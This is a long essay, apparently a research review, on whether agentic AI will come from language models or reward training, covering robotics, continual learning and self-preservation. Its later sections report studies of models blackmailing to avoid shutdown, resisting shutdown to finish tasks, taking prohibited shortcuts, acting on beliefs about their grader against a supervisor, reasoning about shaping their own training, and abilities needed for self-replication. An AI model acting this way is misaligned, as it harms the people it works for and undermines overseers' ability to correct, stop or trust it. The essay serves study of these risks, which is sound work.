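| Gives a speed and direction to a ready-made walking controller | Four-legged robot | The best model scored 54 out of 100 on navigation |
| Accepts, changes or replaces movements proposed by another network | Arm with kitchen tasks | Far more tasks completed than by direct control |

Even the poor results at the top of the table overstate how well the models could control a robot in real time. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between commands. Without the pause, the robot would have fallen over before the next command arrived.

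In the last row, the other network was MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that learned from recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On familiar tasks, every language model made it worse. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did more harm than Opus 4.5 or 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, several of the language models had some successes, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

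Better information helped more than longer reasoning. A pointer that reported the object at a chosen spot and its distance raised Mythos Preview's success with the arm from 6% to 32% on ten tasks. A compass reading helped every model to navigate. The models seem to have had roughly the right plans but lost track of their position. On a physical four-legged robot, none of them could complete a loop of the office corridors, and Grok 4.1 Fast headed towards its target's reflection in a glass door.

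In the robot results, a language model without robotics training can choose where to go and sometimes detect that a movement is about to fail, but making the movements takes a network trained to do so. This supports Javed's point that copying what people say or do won't teach a system to move a body unlike theirs. The results give no reason to train the whole system by reward from the start, since the walking controller and MolmoAct each do one narrow job and contain no other information about offices or kitchens.

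Berman and colleagues also had the language models train controllers. Each model chose the reward, the network and the training schedule, then ran reinforcement learning from random weights for up to four hours. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the most competent controllers for the legged robots. On simpler problems, such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did better by writing a program than by training a controller. The experiment blurs the original question, because a language model is used to train an agent by reward. If this becomes routine, the first AGI that acts in the physical world could contain a part trained from scratch and still have come from a language model.

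### A robot that improves with practice

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, used both pretraining and reward to train one network. Its model π*0.6, from November 2025, began as Gemma 3, a Google model with about four billion parameters that takes in images and text. The company added a component that produces movements and trained the whole network to imitate people operating robots. Up to that point, it was an ordinary vision-language-action model.

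The robots then practised a task repeatedly. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network, a value function, learned from these records to predict how much longer the robot would need to succeed. If a movement brought success closer than expected, the system labelled it "good". The policy then trained on all the movements, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. In use, the policy always receives the "good" label.

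The label works much like the one in Douglas and colleagues' card game, and Physical Intelligence also retrains the model on the model's own attempts.

On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. At the same speed, halving the failure rate would double the successes only if the robot had been failing two times out of three, so unless it started out that badly, it must also have become faster. Imitation gives a network no reason to get faster, but during practice every extra step counted against the robot. In one of the company's demonstrations, the robot made espresso for 13 hours, and in another it folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

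π*0.6 is the clearest case in robotics for starting with a pretrained model and then training it by reward. It also partly supports Sutton's view, because the gains came from the robot's own experience and the system used a value function to evaluate its movements. But the robot started practising with a policy that could already do the tasks some of the time. The result doesn't show how much the Gemma model's knowledge of text and pictures contributed, because the company also had a large collection of robot recordings.

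### Whether anything can replace a robot's own data

Recordings from robots are slow and expensive to collect, so developers would prefer cheaper substitutes, such as simulations, videos of people at work, or recordings of people using hand-held grippers. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at Berkeley, argued in his 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI" that these substitutes can supplement a robot's own data but not replace it.

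To use a substitute, a developer must decide how it corresponds to the real robot, for example which movement of a metal gripper matches which movement of a human hand. The robot can learn only behaviour that works in both settings. Levine thinks a stronger model is likely to make worse use of such data, because it is also better at telling the two settings apart. It can learn that people in videos pick up a cup one way and robots another, and then apply little of what it learned from the people to the robot. The developer can hide the difference, say by removing the hands from the video, but this also removes information that the model needs to understand the scene. Levine sees this as another instance of Sutton's bitter lesson, with the hand-made correspondence as the human idea that eventually limits progress.

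One reader of the essay objected that its argument is a tautology, since the best training for a task is obviously the task itself, and said the useful question is how much of that training a robot needs. A tennis player, for example, can build most of the necessary skill with drills before playing real opponents. Another reader thought simulators might improve faster than models learn to distinguish them from the real world, especially if developers vary the simulated conditions widely enough.

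Results so far show that a fairly small amount of robot data can help a lot. V-JEPA 2, for example, needed very little of it on top of its internet video. That fits Levine's claim that substitutes for real data are useful as a supplement to it. But his argument gives Sutton's side only limited support, because "real data" here includes recordings of people operating the robot by remote control, so a developer could accept everything Levine says and still train by imitation alone.

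A written record of someone using a railway's website leaves out little that an agent needs to do the same job, but a description of someone lifting a plate leaves out nearly everything a robot arm has to do. This is probably a large part of why the same language models can finish hours of research work unaided but complete few kitchen tasks when they have to guide the gripper themselves.

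## Whether a system with fixed weights can learn on the job

Developers normally stop changing a language model's weights before customers start using it. An agent that works in a travel agency for a year can keep notes about its clients and about a railway's new website, but the network that reads those notes doesn't change. This has become the main argument against starting from a language model. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that it makes no sense to say a system has PhD-level expertise if it no longer learns.

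### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed base this view on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate it. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to adjust when it moves to a new part.

They don't think developers can avoid this by generating more training data. A program that generates data covers a much smaller world than the real one, and people have to decide which data are worth having. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. A company could hire experts to simulate the echoes, or it could let the drone learn by flying. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving cars trained mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers must have kept correcting the simulator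 after comparing it with real roads. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

The hypothesis is plausible, but it implies only that an agent has to adapt. An agent can also adapt by reading its own notes, so Sutton and Javed need a further argument that the weights have to change.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, who favours a brain-like design, offered such a reason in March 2026. He starts from systems that clearly do learn, such as AlphaZero or the deep Q network, a program that learned to play Atari games by reward. Each has one rule for choosing actions and another for permanently changing its weights, and together these can take it from random play to expert play. The argument then goes as follows:

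1. Train a transformer to imitate a deep Q network's moves over a million steps, while the deep Q network improves from novice to expert. Then freeze the transformer's weights.
2. If the deep Q network kept training, it could go on to find strategies that appear nowhere in the recording. A good imitation of it as a learner would have to do the same.
3. With unlimited computing power, an ideal imitator could work out the learning algorithm behind the moves and run it. Real training can find only the fixed transformer that comes closest.
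4. That transformer can change only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input. It would have to use them to reproduce what the other network achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps.
5. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. The only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it, and a system that runs it is no longer just imitating.

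He accepts that activations can imitate a few weight updates. He thinks a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. But he doesn't think it can imitate the learning during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to years of developing a field that is missing from its training data.

Byrnes later clarified that this argument is about whether imitating a learner can teach a network to keep learning, and doesn't depend on how much of a commercial model's ability comes from RL. He also holds the stronger view that RL can't teach this to a network with fixed weights, because the activations would still have to perform the same task.

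Critics replied that although each token passes through a fixed number of layers, a model can write down a conclusion and read it back, so the number of layers doesn't limit the length of a chain of reasoning. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then give it a textbook on the subject. The model must understand matrices before it can understand eigenvectors, and each time it produces a token it has to make sense of the textbook and its own notes from scratch. He predicted that it would make no progress, though nobody had tried this when he wrote. One critic thought RL could teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers could easily use.

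The results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar game by taking notes. But the games use ideas the model already has, such as objects and movement, and Byrnes says that combining familiar ideas in new ways isn't the kind of learning he means. The results therefore count against the broader claim that such a model can't learn anything new, but not against his claim.

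### Networks that imitate a learner

In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind had tried something close to the first step of Byrnes's argument. They recorded RL agents learning many related tasks, such as finding a hidden goal in a dark room, and trained a transformer to predict the agents' next actions from long stretches of these records. With its weights fixed, the transformer then used the growing record of its own attempts to improve at new tasks of the same type, sometimes faster than the agents it had imitated. They called the method algorithm distillation.

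This is real improvement without weight changes, a form of in-context reinforcement learning. However, the new tasks were very similar to the old ones. A network could do well in the dark room by learning to search it and then return to the square that gave a reward, without acquiring a general way to learn.

Byrnes proposed separating the two by stopping the recording of the teacher well before it masters a task, then seeing whether the student goes on to discover better strategies than any it has seen. He knew of no paper in which a system passed this test. A defender pointed to OmniRL, a later system that was trained on randomly generated tasks and adapted to quite different ones, but it didn't outperform good agents trained by ordinary RL.

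Another reader trained a small network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and found that the network kept learning until round 100. A network with fixed weights can evidently carry out a simple learning rule. But that strategy only has to track how often each machine was played and how much it paid, while a deep Q network adjusts a huge number of interdependent weights.

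### How far notes can go

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, argues that notes could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories that it always sees and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the model can take in a million tokens at once and needs half of that for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the memories fill the other half in 50 days. At 100 tokens per task, they take 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and shorten them.

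According to the essay, current notes are weak because they are hard to write. The model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. The essay suggests training this skill by rewarding notes according to how well later copies perform with them, minus a penalty for length. Some of the later tasks would be unrelated to the notes, so that the model also learns when to ignore them. The Alibaba team rewarded notes in much this way in its frozen-lake experiment, and the results suggest that a model can learn the skill.

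The essay concedes that notes provide information and that any gain in intelligence has to wait for the next model. Byrnes similarly says that no set of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert. That is true of the teenager, but a language model has already read the textbooks in most fields. In a travel agency, it mostly lacks information, such as which clients hate changing trains, and notes can supply that. Notes are much less likely to be enough for an agent that has to develop a new science.

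### Teaching new skills without losing old ones

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model on what happens at work. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network learned earlier. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable", but researchers have known about it for more than 35 years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

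Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reduced forgetting by having a model teach itself. A teacher copy of the model is given a request and an expert's example, while a student copy is given only the request and writes its own answer. Training moves the student's probability for each token closer to the teacher's. Because the student learns from its own answers, its behaviour changes less than if it copied the expert directly.

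Under the assumption that the example turns the model into a nearly ideal policy for the task, the method is equivalent to RL with the reward

$$r(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi_k(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the request, $c$ the example, $y$ the answer and $\pi_k$ the current model. Suppose the model gives a 10% probability to booking through a cheaper foreign site, and 60% after reading how a clerk did it. The reward for that choice is $\log 6$, or about 1.8.

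Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three skills in turn: tool use, chemistry questions and medical questions. With self-distillation it learned each one and kept the others. With ordinary imitation, its performance on each skill dropped once training moved on to the next. They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles:

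| How the model got the facts | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Imitation of written answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Fixed weights, with the right article supplied | 91% | 100% |

In the last row, notes have the advantage, at least when the agent can find the right one. For skills, self-distillation also improved results when the model had up to 128 attempts, so it did more than raise the reliability of answers the model could already produce.

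The method works better with larger models. It did worse than ordinary imitation at 3 billion parameters, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion. It needs about 2.5 times as much computation, and some forgetting remains. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes how related methods fail in models that reason at length. In these experiments, people chose the lessons and supplied the examples, whereas an agent at work would have to decide for itself what was worth learning.

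### A changing world

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study from July, defines continual learning as becoming more competent while the world changes. It compared eight methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some rewrote the model's instructions, some changed its weights, and others compressed what it had read. No method did well at everything:

| What changed | Best results | Worst results |
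|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score in all three | Rewriting the prompt gave a large gain in finance, nearly all of it lost during biology |
| Facts in Wikipedia, month by month | RL learned some of the changes without steadily losing other facts | Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
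| The link between company reports and share prices, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years | RL got worse on both earlier and later years |

Self-distillation's failure on Wikipedia isn't a clean test of Shenfeld and colleagues' method, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that has seen an example. In this study the teacher was the model from the previous stage, so it pulled the student back towards outdated facts. The model tested was also small and answered without reasoning first.

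A fourth test comes closest to a real deployment. An agent works in a simulated Gmail on chains of steps, where each step depends on earlier ones. For example, it creates a label, renames it, and applies it to an email. A playbook of advice drawn from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, with no change to its weights. An 8-billion-parameter model failed every chain of more than one step until it was trained on a stronger agent's successful runs. It then completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

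Ten steps give an agent very little experience, and the smaller model learned from another agent before the test rather than from its own work during it. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains that researchers measure how smart agents are but not how much they learn, and has been designing benchmarks that measure learning. A convincing benchmark would test an agent over months of related work and compare it with a copy that hadn't done that work.

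### Retraining every few hours

Composer, a coding agent made by Cursor, is the clearest commercial example of learning on the job. Cursor collects data on how users respond to the agent, uses it to train the agent further by reinforcement learning, tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become worse. One cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because the data should come from a model nearly identical to the one being trained.

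According to Daily Dose of Data Science, in a comparison on live users, code written by the retrained Composer 1.5 stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and complaints in follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the retraining depends on Cursor's engineers and computers. All users share the retrained model, so the agent doesn't learn one customer's job as a new employee would. Still, its weights change in response to the consequences of its own work, which is much of what Sutton asks for. A later version, Composer 2.5, started from Kimi, an existing language model (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor built Composer 2.5).

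Other designs change some of the weights during use. Google's Titans adds a small memory network that updates whenever it encounters something surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines fast layers that change immediately with slow layers that stay stable. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. It wasn't tested on learning new skills in real settings, and the largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters.

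A model can edit its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model tools for reading and changing its weights, along with its graded answers to mathematics problems. The tools blocked ordinary training, so the model had to choose every change by reasoning. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

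The model had been losing marks partly because it got stuck. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. The task was to reduce failures of this kind, so the edit probably helped the model use what it already knew. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions. Each session started from the original weights, so the improvements didn't build on one another. A 9-billion-parameter model given the same task reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

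### A prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August 2025 that the problem might be less difficult than it seemed. With less than a month of 2026 left, the prediction hasn't come true in a sense that Sutton or Byrnes would accept. In late November, Fan and colleagues still described a language model as "trained once and frozen". The start-up Noeri, quoted by Clark, describes most AI the same way and says this is why the company exists.

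Douglas could defend a weaker version of his claim, since "satisfying" might only mean good enough for useful work. Agents now learn unfamiliar games from their own notes, and Cursor's users get a retrained model within hours. But the July study found a different weakness in each method tested, and nobody has publicly shown an agent that builds up skills over months of work without people managing its training. Laboratories may have better methods they haven't released.

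### Frozen weights and language models

Byrnes makes a good case that imitation alone isn't enough for open-ended learning. A model with fixed weights may learn an office's habits from its notes, but none of these experiments shows one developing a new field over years, and algorithm distillation has so far worked on much simpler problems. The answerer's test may not require learning on that scale, since most people manage in the world without developing a new field. It does require an agent to cope when websites, prices and other people change, but notes and occasional retraining may be enough for that.

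A system that began as a language model might still be enough, because its developer can keep training the weights, as Cursor does, instead of freezing them. A self-distillation loop would count as continual learning by Byrnes's own standard, because it keeps changing the weights. He doubts that such a loop would let language models form and retain new concepts, but he treats this as a separate question, and his argument about imitation doesn't settle it. Javed worries that a conventionally trained network never learned how to keep learning. Shenfeld and colleagues' results are modest evidence against that, because they cover only three skills in a row.

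The evidence therefore supports the first conclusion but doesn't prove the second. This is a bigger problem for nahoj's scenario than for language models in general. If an agent has to keep learning from the results of its actions, someone, or the agent itself, will have to keep training it after the first prompt.

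## Whether plans to keep existing come from reward or from text

The answerer's test asks for a program that succeeds at plans to keep itself running. To do this entirely on its own, a program would have to want to continue, work out how, and then manage it. In nahoj's scenario, a user could supply the wish simply by asking. ("Want" here means only that a system tends to choose actions that keep it running, whatever goes on inside it.)

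### Where a wish to continue could come from

One possible source is instrumental reasoning. An agent can achieve very little once somebody has switched it off, so staying on helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in 2012, and another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, later proved a version of it. Suppose an agent can leave its off switch alone or interfere with it. Let $g$ be the chance of shutdown if it leaves the switch alone, $f$ the smaller chance if it interferes, $U$ the value it expects from staying on, and $P$ the value it expects if it is off. Interfering then gains it

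$$(g-f)(U-P)$$

Suppose the booking agent gets the right ticket 80% of the time if it stays on and never if it is off. If interfering with the switch lowers the chance of shutdown from 30% to 10%, it raises the chance of getting the ticket from 56% to 72%. Thornley's theorem reaches a similar result from weaker assumptions. An agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on to what it expects if it is shut down, and it will press the switch itself if it prefers the reverse.

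In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself, only about its consequences. But the booking agent would leave the switch alone if it valued doing so at more than 0.16 of a ticket. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat something horrible he found on a walk but drops it when asked.

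The argument applies to any system that chooses actions for their effects, including a planner with a learned world model, whether or not it was trained with rewards. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might strengthen the tendency to plan for survival, because it rewards agents for finishing despite obstacles, and an agent can treat shutdown as another obstacle. But it would teach survival directly only if the agent sometimes faced the threat of shutdown during training.

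The wish could also come from text. Most people want to live, and so do most fictional characters, including many of the computers in science fiction. If a language model simulates characters, it will also simulate their wish to live. The network itself stops after responding to a prompt and shows no sign of wanting anything before the next one, which is a common objection. But a scaffold that keeps calling the network can keep the character going.

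If a model's plans to keep existing come from text, base models should already show them, and training on different text should change them. If they come from reward, they should increase during RL. If they come from instrumental reasoning, they should appear mainly when continuing to run helps with the task.

### Changing only the text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the first explanation by pretraining four language models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers then told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One was what a developer would want, and the other would help an AI achieve many different aims, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. None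 of the models had received reward training.

| What the model read about AI | Undesired choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Undesired choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount on the internet | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| The usual amount, plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| The usual amount, plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

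Text alone can therefore greatly change these choices. The results are weaker evidence that ordinary text gives a model a strong wish to survive. Random guessing would produce the undesired choice half the time, so 45% is slightly better than guessing. The scenarios also covered flattery and deception, so the scores don't measure self-preservation alone.

The differences partly survived later training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model originally trained on the usual text still made the undesired choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on the usual text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already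 been trained on many examples of it.

Researchers can also deliberately teach a model this behaviour through imitation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on examples of an AI arguing that replacing it would lose useful context and unfinished work. In a test conversation about moving to a new system, one of these models kept recommending that it stay available, even though the user had repeatedly asked only for a short incident note. It argued openly for its own survival, without refusing or deceiving anyone.

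### Blackmail in a story

The best-known case of a model trying to avoid shutdown comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude 4 in 2025. The model read fictional emails showing that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, rather than training that had accidentally encouraged blackmail. When the model was run as an agent with tools, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it predicted an AI in such a story would do.

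Two results support this. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that behaviour kept improving during RL, which they took as evidence that reward was not the cause. But they had chosen training environments that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment can't show what happens when the reward is for finishing a long task by any means.

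The models' written reasoning makes the two explanations harder to separate. One model, which the prompt had told to serve American interests, justified the blackmail by writing that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". This is almost exactly Bostrom's argument, but the model may have produced it because a clever fictional AI would think that way. Instrumental reasoning in a transcript therefore doesn't prove that reward training produced it.

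### Following a model through training

Early evidence suggested that plans to keep existing come from reward. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires about their preferences. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals, and models with more RL from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But that kind of RL doesn't teach a model to carry out long tasks, and the questionnaires measured only what models said about themselves.

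Yufei He and colleagues addressed the question more directly in 2025 by comparing models trained by RL to reason with models trained on human feedback. Their 76 scenarios covered behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of oneself and deceiving people. But finished models usually differ in more than their use of RL, so a gap between them is hard to attribute to reward.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used the same scenarios on three versions of Qwen3, including the base model. He added a sentence or two to each prompt that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the job or told it to be open and accept being overruled. Another language model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed the behaviour:

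| Qwen3 version | Encouraged, 4B | Encouraged, 30B | Discouraged, 4B | Discouraged, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 60% | 24% | 25% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 72% | 82% | 4% | 3% |
| Trained to reason at length | 82% | 73% | 10% | 4% |

The base models could write such plans before any reward training. Later training made the models somewhat more likely to write them when encouraged, but it did more to make them stop when told to. Reasoning training had no consistent effect. When the prompt encouraged such plans, reasoning-trained models wrote them more often than instruction-trained models at 4 billion parameters, but less often at 30 billion. Hoscilowicz didn't include a neutral prompt, so we can't tell from the results how often any version would suggest such plans unprompted.

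A better way to isolate the effect of reward is to test the same model repeatedly while it trains. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, did this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. After training to imitate worked examples, the model gave instrumental responses in 25% of the 76 scenarios. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 38%. The final stage was RL on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The rate reached 46% after 200 steps, then fell to 22% after 800 and 12% at the end. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 36% before the last two stages to 22% after them.

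Most of the early rise therefore came before RL, and longer RL reversed it. This is evidence against the idea that reward always strengthens self-preservation. It is weaker evidence about agents, because continuing to run does little to help a model earn a reward for solving a mathematics problem. The measurements are also rough. The two language models that judged the responses agreed only 55% of the time at the peak, and a limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut off some longer responses.

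A fourth comparison had a similar result. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when answering as that system, but recommended switching when answering as the replacement.

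Qwen3-30B did this 77% of the time in its instruction-following version and 33% in its RL-trained reasoning version. The reasoning itself may explain this gap better than the RL does. With reasoning turned off and the weights unchanged, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 42% to 86%. Also, a model that argues for whichever system it is playing may be doing so only because the role calls for it.

### When staying on helps with the task

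Another group of tests examines what a model does when shutdown would interrupt its work. Palisade Research had 13 models solve a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that they would be shut down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports Palisade's suggestion that RL on mathematics and programming might be part of the cause. This is plausible, because such training rewards a model for finishing its problems.

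But the models seem to have resisted shutdown almost entirely to finish the problems. A plain instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, though only to 72% in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models with clearer instructions about how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have made a character that wanted to live resist harder.

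Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, studied the same question in more realistic office work. They gave ten models seven tasks, each with an approved method and a useful shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, the agent must finish an analysis before the company retires the machine it is working on. The agent can ask for an extension or interfere with the shutdown. The researchers varied one condition at a time, such as how important the task was or whether the approved method worked.

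The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these. Blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Neither saying that the task was critical nor adding that the agent's existence was at stake had a comparable effect. The models broke the rules mainly when they couldn't finish otherwise, as one would expect from instrumental reasoning. However, several shortcuts, such as taking another team's budget, had nothing to do with survival. The experiment also included no base models, so it can't show whether the behavior came from RL.

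### Planning around training

RL might contribute more to a system's plans to keep existing than to its wish to do so. To plan for its own future, a system needs to consider what other people or programs will do to it, and during RL the most important of these is the grader, the program that assigns the reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined copies of o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. They fine-tuned each copy on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave the model a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

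| Stage of the RL run | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On average across 14 programming tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on coding style, while its sensitivity to other people's preferences changed much less. So RL can teach a model to act on what it thinks its grader rewards, even against its developer's wishes.

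Whether this leads to self-preservation depends on why the model seeks approval. If approval is its only goal, it should accept a shutdown whenever it predicts that the grader will reward acceptance. If it seeks approval to keep training from changing its goals, it already has a plan to preserve them. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't distinguish between these motives.

Three months later, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reported reasoning closer to the second motive. While reading transcripts of ordinary tests, the researchers noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might affect later models. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the tests didn't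 mention training.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders during RL. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model during RL. That model sometimes avoided an action because training might reinforce it, and sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training. These cases make it more likely that RL encourages planning beyond the current task, but neither includes a comparison with the same model before RL.

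GLM-5.3 was also trying to preserve a way of behaving rather than a running program, and it seemed to believe that its developers wanted that behaviour. A model could care about preserving its behaviour and still accept being switched off. But a model with goals its developers didn't want could use the same reasoning to keep those goals by behaving well during training.

### From a plan to success

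Carrying out a plan to survive depends on ability. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 wrote sensible plans but failed at the details. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides the abilities a model would need to replicate itself into four categories: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy on other computers, and keeping that copy running.

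Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude from benchmarks of this kind that leading models can perform tasks in each of these categories when someone prompts them or gives them a suitable scaffold. Doing all the tasks in sequence is harder, because small chances of failure compound and the model would have to deal with whatever went wrong. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Palisade's researchers thought the models they tested couldn't yet plan independently well enough to survive in any meaningful way.

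OpenAI's figures for research work show that the newest agents are much better at long tasks, and some of that improvement should carry over to a program keeping itself running without permission. But OpenAI's staff want their agents to succeed, whereas people might try to stop such a program.

RL therefore doesn't seem necessary for the wish to keep existing, which a prompt or a few stories can supply. It isn't necessary for writing a survival plan either, since base models do that when encouraged, though RL may lead models to plan around their own training. The strongest argument for needing RL is that a survival plan has many steps, and developers currently rely on RL to make agents reliable over many steps. A base model with an excellent scaffold might still carry out such a plan, but models without RL are weakest at this, and the answerer's test counts only plans that work.

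## Whether a language model trained by reward counts as designed to be an agent

The agents that come closest to passing the answerer's test in 2026 started as language models and then learned from reward. The answerer would say that their developers designed them as agents, but it is just as accurate to say that they came from language models. At least four criteria could decide whether "designed as an agent" fits: what the developers wanted, whether the system's behaviour depends on what its actions cause, where its abilities came from, and whether the network itself acts or only portrays a character who does.

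### What the developers wanted

The simplest test of whether a model was designed to be an agent is what its developers trained it for. Amazon's team trained a language model to call tools because they wanted an agent, so their model passes. The original ChatGPT was also trained with RL, but it fails because that training was meant to produce answers people liked. Learning from reward is therefore not enough to count as what the answerer called training a model "to be an agent with RL".

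But purpose depends on the people who build a network, so two identical networks could be classified differently. A hobbyist who pretrains a model to complete stories hasn't designed an agent, while a laboratory that pretrains the same model in 2026 probably intends to turn it into one. If that intention counts, most new base models from large laboratories count as designed to be agents before anyone has trained them to act. Similarly, someone who writes a scaffold that lets a base model click on fares clearly means to build an agent, but may never have trained anything.

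### Whether behaviour depends on consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This definition doesn't mention anyone's intentions.

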